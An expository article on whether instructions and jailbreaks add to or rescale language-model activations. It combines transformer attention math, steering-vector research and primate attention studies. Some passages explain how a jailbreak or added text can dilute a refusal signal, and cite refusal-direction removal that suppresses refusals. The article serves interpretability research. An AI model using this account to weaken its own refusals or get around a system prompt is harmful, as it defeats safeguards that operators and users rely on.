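# Additive and multiplicative effects of instructions and jailbreaks on language model activations

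## What it means to add to an activation or to scale it

Large language models are programs that continue text. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, then train them further to act as assistants, which includes refusing some requests. After training, two kinds of text can still change which requests a model refuses. Whoever deploys the model can place a system prompt before the conversation, and a user can type a jailbreak to get around the model's restrictions. Both work by changing activations, the numbers a model computes as it turns input text into output text. The change can add to those numbers, multiply them, or do both. Knowing which happens can help explain why a few lines from a user sometimes undo the effect of a system prompt.

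Most writers of system prompts are businesses building a product on someone else's model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, calls them operators. One of its examples is an airline whose system prompt forbids discussing current weather, even if a customer asks, presumably because the customer might take the answer as advice about delays. Operators can also loosen restrictions, for instance to allow violence in a fiction-writing app.

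A jailbreak is input text that gets a model to do something its training or system prompt is meant to prevent. A model can be better at resisting jailbreaks that target its training than those that target its system prompt. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download. Both roughly matched the company's o4-mini model against known jailbreaks, but they were worse at following a system message when a user tried to get around it. In one test, the system message forbade the phrase "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to get the model to say it. The larger model passed 78% of the time, the smaller 64% and o4-mini 92%. OpenAI had trained both models to rank system messages above user messages. They had to learn this ranking because a model receives everything as one sequence of text, with markers showing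 who wrote which part.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In OpenAI's two models, each vector has 2,880 numbers. The smaller model has 24 layers and the larger has 36.

Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and treat it as a communication channel. Later layers can read what an earlier layer added, and it stays in the sum unless another layer adds its negative.

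A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on one token's vector at a time. The attention part moves information between tokens, and it consists of attention heads that run side by side (64 per layer in the gpt-oss models). Each head puts a weight on the current token and every earlier one, then copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Its output at position i is

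W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the residual vector at position j, A_ij is the weight on that position, and the matrices W_V and W_O fix what the head copies and how it writes the result. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the choice of tokens is separate from the choice of what to copy. A head can shift its weight from the user's request to the system prompt while W_V and W_O stay exactly as they were. They worked this out on toy models of at most two layers, with the feed-forward parts left out, but *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the same reading-and-writing account of transformers with both parts. Attention is how a system prompt gets to have any effect on the reply at all, since nothing else in a layer carries information from one token to another.

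It is less settled how a vector of 2,880 numbers could represent that a request is harmful. The usual working hypothesis is that a model represents a property as a direction, called a feature axis, in the space of possible vectors. Let v be a vector of length 1 in that direction and h the residual vector at a token. The dot product v·h (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is a single number a, the value of the feature at that token.

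There is decent evidence that such axes affect behaviour. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built vectors for 1,035 pairs of opposed features and added them to the residual streams of models from three families while the models were writing. The vectors steered all three families. This supports the idea of a feature axis, but it doesn't show that a model changes its own features by addition, because the experimenters tested only addition.

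### The two changes

Let a be a feature's value before some intervention and a' its value afterwards. The simplest description that allows both kinds of change is

a' = g·a + b

The offset b adds the same amount whatever the starting value, and the gain g multiplies the starting value. A pure offset has g = 1, and a pure gain has b = 0.

Suppose a refusal feature has a value of 8 on a harmful request and 1 on a harmless one, in arbitrary units. An offset of −4 changes these values to 4 and −3. The negative value only means that the vector points to the other side of zero on that axis. A gain of 0.5 changes the original values to 4 and 0.5. An effect can also combine an offset and a gain, and the table includes an example.

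| | Before | Offset −4 | Gain 0.5 | Gain 0.75, offset −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless request | 1 | −3 | 0.5 | −1.25 |
| Gap between them | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 5.25 |

The top row is the same for all three interventions. A test that uses only harmful requests at this starting level will show a drop from 8 to 4 but not which intervention caused it, and any other gain g and offset b with 8g + b = 4 would fit equally well. The harmless request distinguishes the interventions. An offset lowers both readings by the same amount and keeps the gap at 7, whereas a gain of 0.5 halves the gap, so whatever reads the feature next receives more similar values for the two requests.

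An offset to the full residual vector has the form h' = h + b·v. Researchers call this activation steering, and the steering vector is b·v, or v multiplied by its strength. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made one by subtracting a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on "Love". When they added this difference, the model continued a prompt beginning "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. They compare such vectors to "virtual bias terms", a bias being the constant that a layer adds to its output regardless of input. *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that adding a steering vector to a layer's output is equivalent to editing the layer's bias.

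A gain along v is

h' = h + (g − 1)(v·h)v

We can check this by taking the dot product of both sides with v. Since v has length 1, v·v = 1, and the right side becomes v·h + (g − 1)(v·h), which is g(v·h). The feature's value has changed from a to g·a, and the part of h perpendicular to v is unchanged. Setting g = 0 gives h' = h − (v·h)v, which removes h's component along v. Both requests in the example then have a feature value of 0, so this direction no longer distinguishes them.

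So removing a direction is a gain, while adding one is an offset. The best-known result in the area used both operations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) suppressed refusals in 13 chat models by removing one direction and produced refusals of harmless requests by adding it. These experiments show that the direction matters, but not whether a system prompt or a jailbreak scales the activation along it or adds to it.

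*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) expresses a family of steering methods in the same form, ωa + β, applied to single activations. This is g·a + b in the notation used here. Six of the eight earlier methods in the paper's comparison fix ω at 1, so they only add an offset. AURA sets β to 0 and scales down the neurons that respond to toxic text. Detzero sets ω to 0, which replaces the activation with a constant. Offsets are therefore prominent in this literature in good part because researchers chose to build methods that use them.

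### Where zero is

A gain needs a zero point to multiply from, and the zero vector may be a poor choice. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues that typical activations often lie far from the zero vector, and that the usual level of a behaviour in a network is seldom "none". In the example, the harmless level is 1. A gain of 0.5 around that level takes 8 to 4.5 and leaves 1 unchanged. In the original units this is a' = 0.5a + 0.5, which is a gain plus an offset. Moving the zero point changes the offset b but not the gain g, so a measured gain is more robust than a measured offset, and a claim about an offset needs a stated baseline whenever g differs from 1.

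Marshall and colleagues found that one recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced gibberish when they removed the refusal direction, but wrote coherent text when they instead moved the feature to its average level on harmless prompts.

A method's name does not always show whether it adds or scales. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes "additive subspace steering", which takes an activation's deviation from the mean within a chosen subspace, multiplies it by α and adds the result to the activation. This multiplies the deviation within that subspace by 1 + α, so by the definitions above it is a gain around the mean.

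### Why averages mix the two

Many studies of instructions rely on a difference of means. Researchers record activations on a batch of requests with the instruction, record them again without it, average each set and subtract. If the change on a feature axis is a' = g·a + b, then the average change is

E[a'] − E[a] = (g − 1)·E[a] + b

where E[a] is the average starting value. The subtraction returns one number, to which both gain and offset contribute. It also returns a vector that points along v in either case, so the direction of the result is no help.

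With equal numbers of the two requests in the example, the average starting value is 4.5. A gain of 0.5 and an offset of −2.25 both lower this average by 2.25. Suppose the instruction actually applies the gain, but a researcher uses the measured average difference as a steering vector and adds it to the activation for each request. The values become 5.75 and −1.25, whereas the instruction would have produced 4 and 0.5. The steering vector reproduces the average but gives the wrong value for each request. Such a vector could still reproduce much of the instruction's effect on behaviour, so successful steering is weaker evidence for an offset than it looks.

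The spread of the readings carries information that the average throws away. An offset leaves the standard deviation of a feature unchanged, while a gain multiplies it by the size of g. Rodríguez and colleagues use this in their analysis. For two bell-shaped distributions with means m_a and m_b and standard deviations σ_a and σ_b, the map that carries the first onto the second is

T(a) = (σ_b/σ_a)(a − m_a) + m_b

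and it reduces to a plain shift by m_b − m_a only if the two spreads are equal. On toxic and non-toxic sentences in the model Gemma2-2B, they were not. Those were different sentences, though, and not the same sentences with and without an instruction, so the measurement is a warning about mean shifts in general more than evidence of what instructions do.

A better design runs each request with and without the instruction, then plots the first reading against the second. The slope of the line is g and its intercept is b. The two requests in the example give a slope of (4 − (−3))/(8 − 1) = 1 for the offset and (4 − 0.5)/(8 − 1) = 0.5 for the gain. A real experiment would need many requests with well-spread starting values, and the points might not fall on a line.

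Averaging over the tokens of a reply causes a similar problem. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that a prompt is equivalent to one constant steering vector only if its effect lies along a single direction and has the same size at every token. When Llama-3.2-3B was prompted to be sycophantic, the size varied a good deal from token to token. This is evidence against a constant vector, but it doesn't establish a gain, which requires the change to grow in proportion to the starting value.

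A model may use the variation in activations from token to token. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested rescaling each token's value along a single axis and, separately, adding the same amount to every token's value. Neither had an effect as large or as selective as removing the component, which eliminates all variation along the axis and caused a drop of 28.7 percentage points. The paper interprets this to mean that the useful signal lies in the existing pattern of values along the axis, and that the model already uses this signal close to capacity.

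### Where in the model to look

Whether a change is additive or multiplicative can also depend on where it is measured, and the two descriptions can both be correct. Suppose one attention head writes 4 units onto the refusal axis on every request, and the rest of the model supplies 4 on the harmful request and −3 on the harmless one, giving the same totals of 8 and 1 as before. If an instruction reduces that head's output to zero, it applies a gain of 0 to the head. On the refusal axis, both totals drop by 4, to 4 and −3, which is a pure offset.

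Both changes can also be described at the level of the model's final decision, as a higher threshold for refusing. If the model refuses whenever the feature exceeds 5, an offset of −4 has the same effect as raising the threshold to 9, and a gain of 0.5 has the same effect as raising it to 10. In both cases, the model now answers the harmful request, whose original feature value is 8.

Three accounts of instructions and jailbreaks follow from these definitions. On the offset view, a system prompt adds a fixed amount along certain feature axes and a jailbreak adds an opposing amount. On the gain view, both strengthen or weaken the signals that the request produces, so their effect depends on how strong those signals already are. On the normalization view, adding and scaling happen together. New text adds its own signals, and this weakens the existing ones because the model repeatedly rescales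 its activations by a pooled measure of their size.

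## How neuroscience separates gain from offset

Neuroscientists have studied the same question in the visual cortex of monkeys. When a monkey pays attention to something it sees, many neurons there fire faster, and the increase could come from an offset or a gain. (Attention here means the animal's concentration on part of a scene, not what a transformer's attention heads compute.) The experiments suit the question because the animal looks at the same picture in both conditions and only its task changes, much as a language model can receive the same request with and without a system prompt.

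### What attention does to a tuning curve

A visual neuron responds to stimuli in one small part of the visual field, called its receptive field. Many neurons also respond more to some stimuli than to others, so one might fire fastest when the stripes in its receptive field are vertical and more slowly as they tilt. A tuning curve plots the firing rate against a property such as this angle, and it usually has a peak that falls to a low baseline on either side.

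An offset would raise the neuron's whole tuning curve by the same number of spikes per second. A gain would multiply the curve, so the peak would rise more than the sides. Attention might also narrow the curve and make the neuron more selective, which neither a gain nor an offset can do.

In *Effects of Attention on Orientation-Tuning Functions of Single Neurons*, McAdams and Maunsell (1999) trained two monkeys to compare pictures shown half a second apart. Each picture had a striped patch inside the receptive field of the neuron under study and a coloured patch outside it. The monkey reported whether the angle of the stripes matched in some blocks of trials and whether the colours matched in others, always keeping its eyes on a central spot. The researchers recorded 262 neurons in V4, an intermediate stage of visual cortex, with stripes at 12 angles. In the 197 neurons whose tuning curves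 they could fit well in both conditions, attention to the stripes raised the height of the hump by a median of 26% and had no systematic effect on its width.

They also plotted the average attended response at each angle against the unattended one, which tests whether a' = g·a + b. The 12 points fell almost exactly on a line with a slope of 1.32. The line also passed through the neurons' background rate, which is their firing rate with no stimulus present, and attention did not change that rate. So attention multiplied the firing that the stimulus caused. This is a pure gain if responses are measured from the background rate, but if they are measured from zero spikes, the same line also has an offset of −0.32 times the background rate.

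The evidence is much stronger for the group than for single neurons, since only 39 of the 197 neurons individually had a significant change in height.

Treue and Martínez-Trujillo published a similar result the same year for area MT, where neurons respond to the direction of motion. They kept the monkey's attended direction of motion constant and found that attention to a location scaled the tuning curves, as Reynolds and Heeger (2009) recount in *The Normalization Model of Attention*. When Treue and Martínez-Trujillo varied the attended direction in a later study, responses rose in neurons that preferred that direction and fell in neurons that preferred the opposite one. The gain can therefore differ between neurons, strengthening some responses and weakening others.

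### The normalization model

Reynolds and Heeger's model builds on divisive normalization, in which a neuron's input is divided by the pooled activity of many neurons. Leaving out a threshold for firing, the response is

R = A·E / (S + σ)

E is the neuron's drive from the stimulus, and A is the factor by which attention multiplies it (1 for anything unattended). S is the pooled value of A·E across many neurons, including those tuned to other angles and places. The constant σ sets how quickly the response levels off as the stimulus gets stronger. Attention therefore affects both the neuron's own input and the pool that suppresses it.

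For a single stimulus of contrast c, with attention spread evenly over it, this becomes

R = D·γc / (γc + σ)

where γ is the attention factor and D is the highest rate that this stimulus could produce in this neuron. D depends on the angle of the stripes, but the pool doesn't, because it includes neurons tuned to every angle.

Let D be 100 for the neuron's preferred angle and 20 for a poor one, and let c and σ both be 20. Without attention, the responses are 50 and 10. If attention doubles the input (γ = 2), they become 66.7 and 13.3. Both grow by only a third because the suppression grows too. The factor is the same at every angle, so this is a simple gain.

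With two stimuli in the receptive field, each adds to the drive and to the pool:

R = (γ₁c₁D₁ + γ₂c₂D₂) / (γ₁c₁ + γ₂c₂ + σ)

| In the receptive field | Attention elsewhere | Attention on preferred stimulus | Attention on poor stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred stimulus alone | 50 | 66.7 | – |
| Poor stimulus alone | 10 | – | 13.3 |
| Both | 40 | 55 | 35 |

When a neuron's preferred stimulus appears alongside a poor one, attention to the preferred stimulus raises the neuron's response, and attention to the poor one lowers it. The response can fall even though attention never multiplies any input by less than 1, because each input is weighted by its share of the total, as in a transformer's attention heads. Strengthening the poor stimulus therefore reduces the preferred one's weight.

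We can work out the gain and the offset exactly. Keep the monkey's attention on the poor stimulus and let the other stimulus vary in angle, so that D₁ takes different values. The response with attention elsewhere is R = (20D₁ + 400)/60, and with attention on the poor stimulus it is R' = (20D₁ + 800)/80. Eliminating D₁ gives

R' = 0.75R + 5

Attention to one stimulus has multiplied the neuron's response by 0.75 (the gain) and added 5 (the offset), so a response of 40 falls to 35 and a response of 13.3 rises to 15. The offset comes from the poor stimulus's own drive, and the gain comes from the larger pool. If the poor stimulus didn't drive the neuron at all, only the gain would remain.

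Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, proposed a stricter version, in which attention acts only by changing the normalization. The response to several stimuli is a weighted average of the responses each would produce alone, and attention changes the weights. In their simulation, moving attention between a preferred and a non-preferred stimulus inside the receptive field changed the response about six times as much as moving it on and off a single preferred stimulus. The worked example behaves similarly at high contrast. With c at 100 instead of 20, attention adds only 7.6 to the response to the preferred stimulus alone, but moving it between the two stimuli changes the response by 25.

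Lee and Maunsell also tested their version on 25 MT neurons from one monkey. They fitted four parameters to 30 data points per neuron, and the fits explained a median of 95% of the variance. Neurons with weak normalization also showed weak effects of attention, and the line relating the two went almost exactly through the origin. This result is more telling than the fits because it is what we would expect if attention affected the neurons only through normalization.

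Other recordings confirm that attention does more than multiply responses when a second stimulus is present. Helmer, Kozyrev and colleagues (2013), in *Non-multiplicative attentional modulation patterns in area MT*, showed monkeys two patterns of moving dots in one receptive field, with directions 120 degrees apart. The tuning curves had two peaks, and attention changed the peaks' position and shape, which a single multiplier cannot do.

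### Response gain and contrast gain

Researchers can also vary the contrast of the stimulus instead of its angle, and plot the response against the logarithm of contrast. In that plot, response gain stretches the curve vertically, while contrast gain shifts it to the left, as if the stimulus had higher contrast.

The one-stimulus equation produces contrast gain. Dividing the numerator and denominator by γ gives R = D·c/(c + σ/γ), so doubling the input is the same as halving σ, and the neuron reaches any given response at half the contrast. The table compares this contrast gain with a response gain of 1.33 and an offset of 16.7, both chosen to give the same response at 20% contrast.

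| Contrast | Unattended | Contrast gain | Response gain | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| 20% | 50 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 80% | 80 | 88.9 | 106.7 | 96.7 |

The contrast-gain column comes from the same equation and numbers that gave a uniform gain of 1.33 across angles. The same mechanism can therefore look like a simple gain when the experimenter varies the angle but not when they vary the contrast.

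The model can also produce something close to response gain. This happens when the stimulus is large and attention covers only part of it, so that part of the suppressive pool gets no boost:

R = D·γc / (γc + βc + σ)

Here β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the unattended surroundings. With β = 0.5 and γ = 2, attention still raises the response by 20% at very high contrast, where the effect of evenly spread attention disappears. At very low contrast, attention doubles the response in both cases, so the response gain is only approximate.

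Reynolds and Heeger used this model to reconcile two studies of V4 that disagreed. In one, from 2000, attention had large effects at intermediate contrasts and only modest ones at high contrast, which suggests contrast gain. In the other, from 2006, attention raised firing by about 80% at low contrast and about 20% at high contrast, which fits neither pure type. The model produced curves like both when Reynolds and Heeger changed the sizes of the stimulus and the attended region. The first study did use smaller stimuli relative to the receptive fields. But nobody measured the size of the attended region in either study, and Reynolds and Heeger adjusted the parameters until the simulations resembled the data. Their reconciliation is plausible, but the model is so flexible that it needs to be tested with those sizes set in advance.

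Results are clearer for stimulus properties other than contrast. In *Attention enhances stimulus representations in macaque visual cortex* (2016), Daliri, Kozyrev and Treue recorded 80 MT neurons while varying the share of dots that moved together and keeping contrast constant. Attention multiplied the responses by about the same factor at every level, as the normalization model predicts. All three accounts they compared fitted well, but the best was a gain on the whole firing rate, including the background rate. This differs from the V4 result, where the background rate stayed the same.

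### Offsets in primary visual cortex

The case for offsets is strongest in V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Thiele, Pooresmaeili and colleagues (2009) found that attention added roughly the same amount to a neuron's firing at any contrast where the stimulus was visible. They suggested that higher brain areas send down a constant signal that depends mostly on the task. An instruction that added a fixed steering vector to a model's activations would work similarly.

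Sanayei, Herrero and colleagues (2015), in *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1*, recorded 105 neurons in two monkeys while showing bars at 12 angles, either alone or surrounded by other bars. For each neuron, they fitted models in which attention was either additive or multiplicative, and either did or didn't feed into normalization. Additive models fit best for 78 neurons and multiplicative models for the other 27. For 59 of the 105 neurons, the best model was one in which attention adds to the response and bypasses normalization.

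Among the models that bypass normalization, the additive one explained 96.4% of the variance and the multiplicative one 94.1%, a smaller difference than a count of wins suggests. The tuning curves also suggest a mixture of additive and multiplicative effects. A pure offset would raise the floor of the curve without changing the height of the hump, but attention significantly raised both. The surrounding bars acted more like an offset, lowering the floor without significantly changing the height. This is unexpected because suppression by surrounding stimuli is a standard example of divisive normalization.

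McAdams and Maunsell had also recorded from V1, where attention raised the height of the curves by a median of 8% without changing the floor. That looks more like a gain, but they couldn't rule out that small differences in where the monkeys were looking had caused it. Together, the V1 results favour offsets in most neurons and gains in a substantial minority, though the two differ only modestly in how well they fit.

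### How gains can add up to an offset

Brain imaging in people measures the combined activity of many neurons. Several imaging studies had found that attention raises this activity by about the same amount at every contrast, which looks like a pure offset. In *Differing effects of attention in single-units and populations*, Hara, Pestilli and Gardner (2014) asked whether the normalization model, in which attention acts only by multiplication, could produce this result.

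Researchers first scanned five people and estimated that attention spreads about 1.4 times as far across visual cortex as the drive from the stimulus. They then put this ratio into Reynolds and Heeger's model and simulated a whole population of neurons, including those whose preferred position or angle matched the stimulus poorly.

The well-matched neurons received strong drive and relatively weak suppression. They showed response gain, meaning attention raised their firing most at high contrast. The poorly matched neurons received weak drive, and attention had boosted the pool that suppressed them. They showed contrast gain, with the largest increases at lower contrasts. When Hara and colleagues averaged over all the neurons, the two patterns balanced out, and the average rose by a similar amount at every contrast.

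In a hypothetical population of four neurons, one is well matched and has a response gain of 1.5. The other three are poorly matched and respond half as strongly, and attention has the same effect on them as a fourfold increase in contrast.

| Contrast | Well-matched neuron | Each poorly matched neuron | Total of all four | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
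| 5% | 20 → 30 | 10 → 20 | 50 → 90 | 40 |
| 20% | 40 → 60 | 20 → 26.7 | 100 → 140 | 40 |
| 50% | 50 → 75 | 25 → 28.6 | 125 → 160.7 | 35.7 |

From 5% contrast upwards, the total behaves almost as if attention had added 40, although no neuron in the population has an offset. This resemblance disappears at zero contrast, because there is no activity to multiply. In simulations by Hara and colleagues, the average likewise looked like an offset only when the neurons had a small baseline input that attention could also multiply. The average looked more like contrast gain without this input, and like an offset across a wide range of attention sizes when there was enough of it.

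This can explain the imaging results but not those from V1, where Thiele and Sanayei and their colleagues found additive effects in individual neurons. It still means that an offset in an average is weak evidence about the units being averaged. The same caution applies to a feature axis in a language model, which also combines many numbers into one.

A gain in the average response cannot arise if every neuron has a pure offset. If attention added a fixed amount to each neuron's response, the average would also rise by a fixed amount, whatever the stimulus. McAdams and Maunsell's line with a slope of 1.32 was an average over 262 neurons, so fixed offsets alone could not have produced it.

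## Why adding text to a prompt both adds and rescales

New text in a prompt changes an attention head's output in two ways. The head copies something from the new text, which is an offset, and it copies less from everything else, which is a gain below 1. We can derive both effects because a transformer's attention explicitly includes a division, in the softmax. Neuroscientists had to infer their normalization model from recordings and debated how well it fit.

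### How a head divides its weight

A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it can attend to. Each token's score is the dot product of the query and that token's key, leaving out a constant factor. The softmax raises e to the power of each score to get an unnormalized weight, then divides each of these by their total so that the weights sum to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, W_V·x_j.

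Let C be the text already in the prompt and P the new text. Z_C is the sum of the unnormalized weights on C, and S_C is the sum of C's value vectors, each multiplied by its unnormalized weight. Without P, the head outputs o_C = S_C/Z_C. With P, it outputs

o = (S_C + S_P)/(Z_C + Z_P) = (1 − λ)·o_C + λ·o_P

where o_P is what the head would output from P alone, and λ = Z_P/(Z_C + Z_P) is P's attention share. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived this for prefix tuning, which puts trained vectors in front of the input at every layer, where a prompt would put words. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) locates the nonlinearity in the division: extra text simply adds to S and to Z.

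If a is the head's existing output along some feature axis and p is the value P would give alone, then

a' = (1 − λ)·a + λ·p

The gain is 1 − λ and the offset is λp. Both depend on λ, so a text that produces a larger offset by drawing more attention also takes more attention away from everything else.

Suppose a head puts an unnormalized weight of 6 on the user's request, 2 on the system prompt and 2 on the rest of the text. The request's share is 0.6. Adding new text with a weight of 10 brings the total to 20 and cuts the request's share to 0.3, although the request's weight is still 6. Suppose also that on the refusal axis, a harmful request has a value of 10, a harmless request 0, the system prompt 5 and the rest of the text 0. The head's output then depends on the new text's value as follows.

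| New text's value | Output, harmful request | Output, harmless request | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new text | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| −4 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

All three texts halve the gap between the two outputs. The text with a value of 0 has nothing to do with refusal, but it still halves both outputs. The effect of the text with a value of 7 is harder to detect because it leaves the output on the harmful request unchanged, so an experimenter who tested only harmful requests would conclude that the text did nothing.

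Added text always rescales the head's existing output, because e to any power is positive and so λ is always above zero. To leave the output unchanged, the text's contribution would have to match it on every possible request, which no fixed text can do. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* therefore concludes that no prefix is neutral for a standard head unless W_O·W_V is zero, in which case the head writes nothing.

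The rescaling comes entirely from the division. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) analyzes linear attention, a variant that sums the weighted values without dividing. In this variant, new text adds its own sum to the existing one without rescaling it, so the effect is a pure offset.

Even within one head, whether a change is an offset or a gain depends on where we measure it. *COMPASS* (2025), a method for reducing made-up answers, adds a constant to the scores of chosen tokens, which multiplies their unnormalized weights by e raised to that constant. If the new text in the example had started with a weight of 2, its share would have been 2/12, or 0.17. Adding 1.61 to its score multiplies that weight by 5 and raises the share to 10/20, or 0.5. The change is an offset to the scores, a gain on the unnormalized weights, and both on the head's output.

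λ depends on the head and the text. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) reports that unusual typography raised one head's attention by 18.9 percentage points, which reduced the other tokens' total share by the same amount. λ also depends on the text's length relative to the rest of the context. If every token received the same weight, a 200-token system prompt would have a share of 0.5 beside 200 tokens of conversation, but only 0.05 beside 3,800.

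Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, attribute the poor results of prefix tuning on large models to this trade-off. When either the prefix or the input is long, it leaves little weight for the other. They take the prefix out of the softmax and add its contribution separately, so that the input keeps its full weight. In tests with few training examples, their method beat ordinary prefix tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points across six settings. This fits their explanation, but they also replaced the prefix with a more flexible trained matrix, so the improvement can't all be credited to removing the division.

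### Undoing one effect at a time

The head's output is a sum of two terms, so an experimenter can edit each one separately. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) does this for text that carries no evidence about the question but makes the model's answers worse. For the harmful request in the example and a new text with a value of −4, the head's output of 1.5 is the sum of 3.5 from the old text and −2 from the new.

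| Edit to the head's output | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| Remove the new text's term | 3.5 |
| Divide the old text's term by 1 − λ | 5 |
| Do both | 7 |
| Divide the whole output by 1 − λ | 3 |

Removing the offset recovers 2 of the missing 5.5 units, and restoring the gain recovers the other 3.5. These repairs add up at the head's output, but when *The Intrusion Pathway* measured their effects on the model's final predictions for factual questions, the effects did not add up. In Mistral, scaling up the whole output raised the log-probability of the correct answer more than making both repairs did, even though making both restores the head's original output. With short prefixes, scaling up the output also raised the score of a wrong answer. The later layers evidently respond to the size of their input in ways that this formula doesn't cover.

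### What the formula holds fixed

The formula is exact for one head in one layer if the query and C's keys and values are fixed. Whether adding text changes them depends on where the text goes.

Since tokens never attend to later ones, a jailbreak typed after a system prompt cannot change the system prompt's keys or values in any layer. It can change the queries of the tokens after the jailbreak from the second layer on, because those tokens then carry information copied from the jailbreak.

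A system prompt comes before the request, and that is more complicated. In the first layer, the request's keys and values still depend only on its own tokens (and their positions). But the request's tokens attend to the system prompt there, so from the second layer on their keys and values can differ. Write o_C* for the head's output from the altered request. The total change is then

o − o_C = λ·(o_P − o_C) + (1 − λ)·(o_C* − o_C)

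The first term is the effect discussed so far. The second is the system prompt's earlier influence on how the model represents the request, which can take any form, including an offset, a gain above 1, or a nonlinear change. λ also changes because the keys have changed. So for system prompts, the derivation guarantees competition for attention in each head, but not that a harmful request's signal ends up weaker.

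Within a single layer, new text shrinks the attention weights on existing tokens but keeps their proportions, so weights in the ratio 6 : 2 : 2 might become 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. On this basis, Petrov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a prefix can only bias a head's output and cannot redirect its attention within the input. Wang and colleagues accept this for shallow models but found that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably in deep ones, and that longer prefixes changed them more. The two results are compatible because a prefix that alters the residual stream in one layer alters the queries and keys in the next.

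Attention shares also scale offsets as they move from one token to another. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream at two prefix tokens, to which a head gives shares of 1/4 and 3/4. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that adding the vector only at the first token has the same effect on the head's output if the vector is four times as strong. This is exact only if the added vector doesn't change the shares. It can change them by altering the keys' dot products with the query.

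A constant offset added at one layer can turn into a different change for each token at later layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) added one trained vector to every token after the first layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured the resulting change at each later layer. They compared each token's change with the average change using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity averaged 0.96 one layer later, fell to 0.31 near the end of the model and rose to 0.57 at the last layer.

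### How close the match with visual cortex is

In the normalization model of visual cortex, a neuron's response to two stimuli is (γ₁c₁D₁ + γ₂c₂D₂)/(γ₁c₁ + γ₂c₂ + σ). An attention head's output for two stretches of text has nearly the same form.

| Visual cortex | Attention head |
|---|---|
| Contrast times attention factor, γc | Unnormalized weight, e to the power of the score |
| Highest response to that stimulus alone, D | Value on the feature axis |
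| Pool, γ₁c₁ + γ₂c₂ | Sum of the unnormalized weights |
| Constant σ | Nothing, or a learned sink |

In both systems, a stronger competitor multiplies the existing response by the ratio of the old denominator to the new one. This ratio was 60/80, or 0.75, in the cortical example with two stimuli, and it is 10/20, or 0.5, here.

The missing constant, σ, matters most when there is only one input. A neuron responds more strongly when its only stimulus gains contrast, because σ keeps the response below its ceiling. In a standard attention head, a single stretch of text with no competitors already has a share of 1, so doubling all its weights changes nothing.

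Some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, do have such a constant, called a learned sink. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes it as a bias that each head learns and includes in the softmax. The sink takes a share of the weight but contributes no value. With a sink of 5 in our example, the request's share starts at 6/15, or 0.4, and the new text reduces it to 6/25, or 0.24. The gain is now 0.6 instead of 0.5, since a third of the new text's share came from the sink. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar effect in gpt-oss, where trained prefixes took over part of the sink's share in the first layers. A researcher who equates the new text's share with the loss to the old text would therefore overestimate the loss in these models.

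The analogy is weaker in other ways. Firing rates cannot go below zero, but values on a feature axis can, so new text can reverse the sign of a head's output as well as shrink it. A head's attention weights also depend on the query, so the same system prompt may get a large share of the attention at one token of the reply and almost none at the next. And the cortical pool combines many neurons, while each head pools over many tokens within itself. RMSNorm pools across the features of a single token.

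### The division before each block

Before an attention or feed-forward block reads a token's residual vector h, RMSNorm divides h by the root-mean-square of its d entries. This equals |h|/√d, where |h| is the length of h, so the result always has length √d. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned scale that is the same for all tokens. Older models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the entries. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* that this subtraction makes little difference in practice.

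Suppose new text causes the model to add a vector u to the residual stream vector h, and u is perpendicular to h and just as long. By Pythagoras, the sum is √2 times as long as h. RMSNorm divides by this greater length, so every feature of h reaches the next block at 1/√2, or about 0.71, of its earlier value. If u is instead k times as long as h, the factor is 1/√(1 + k²).

| Length of added vector relative to h | Factor on the features of h |
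|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 |

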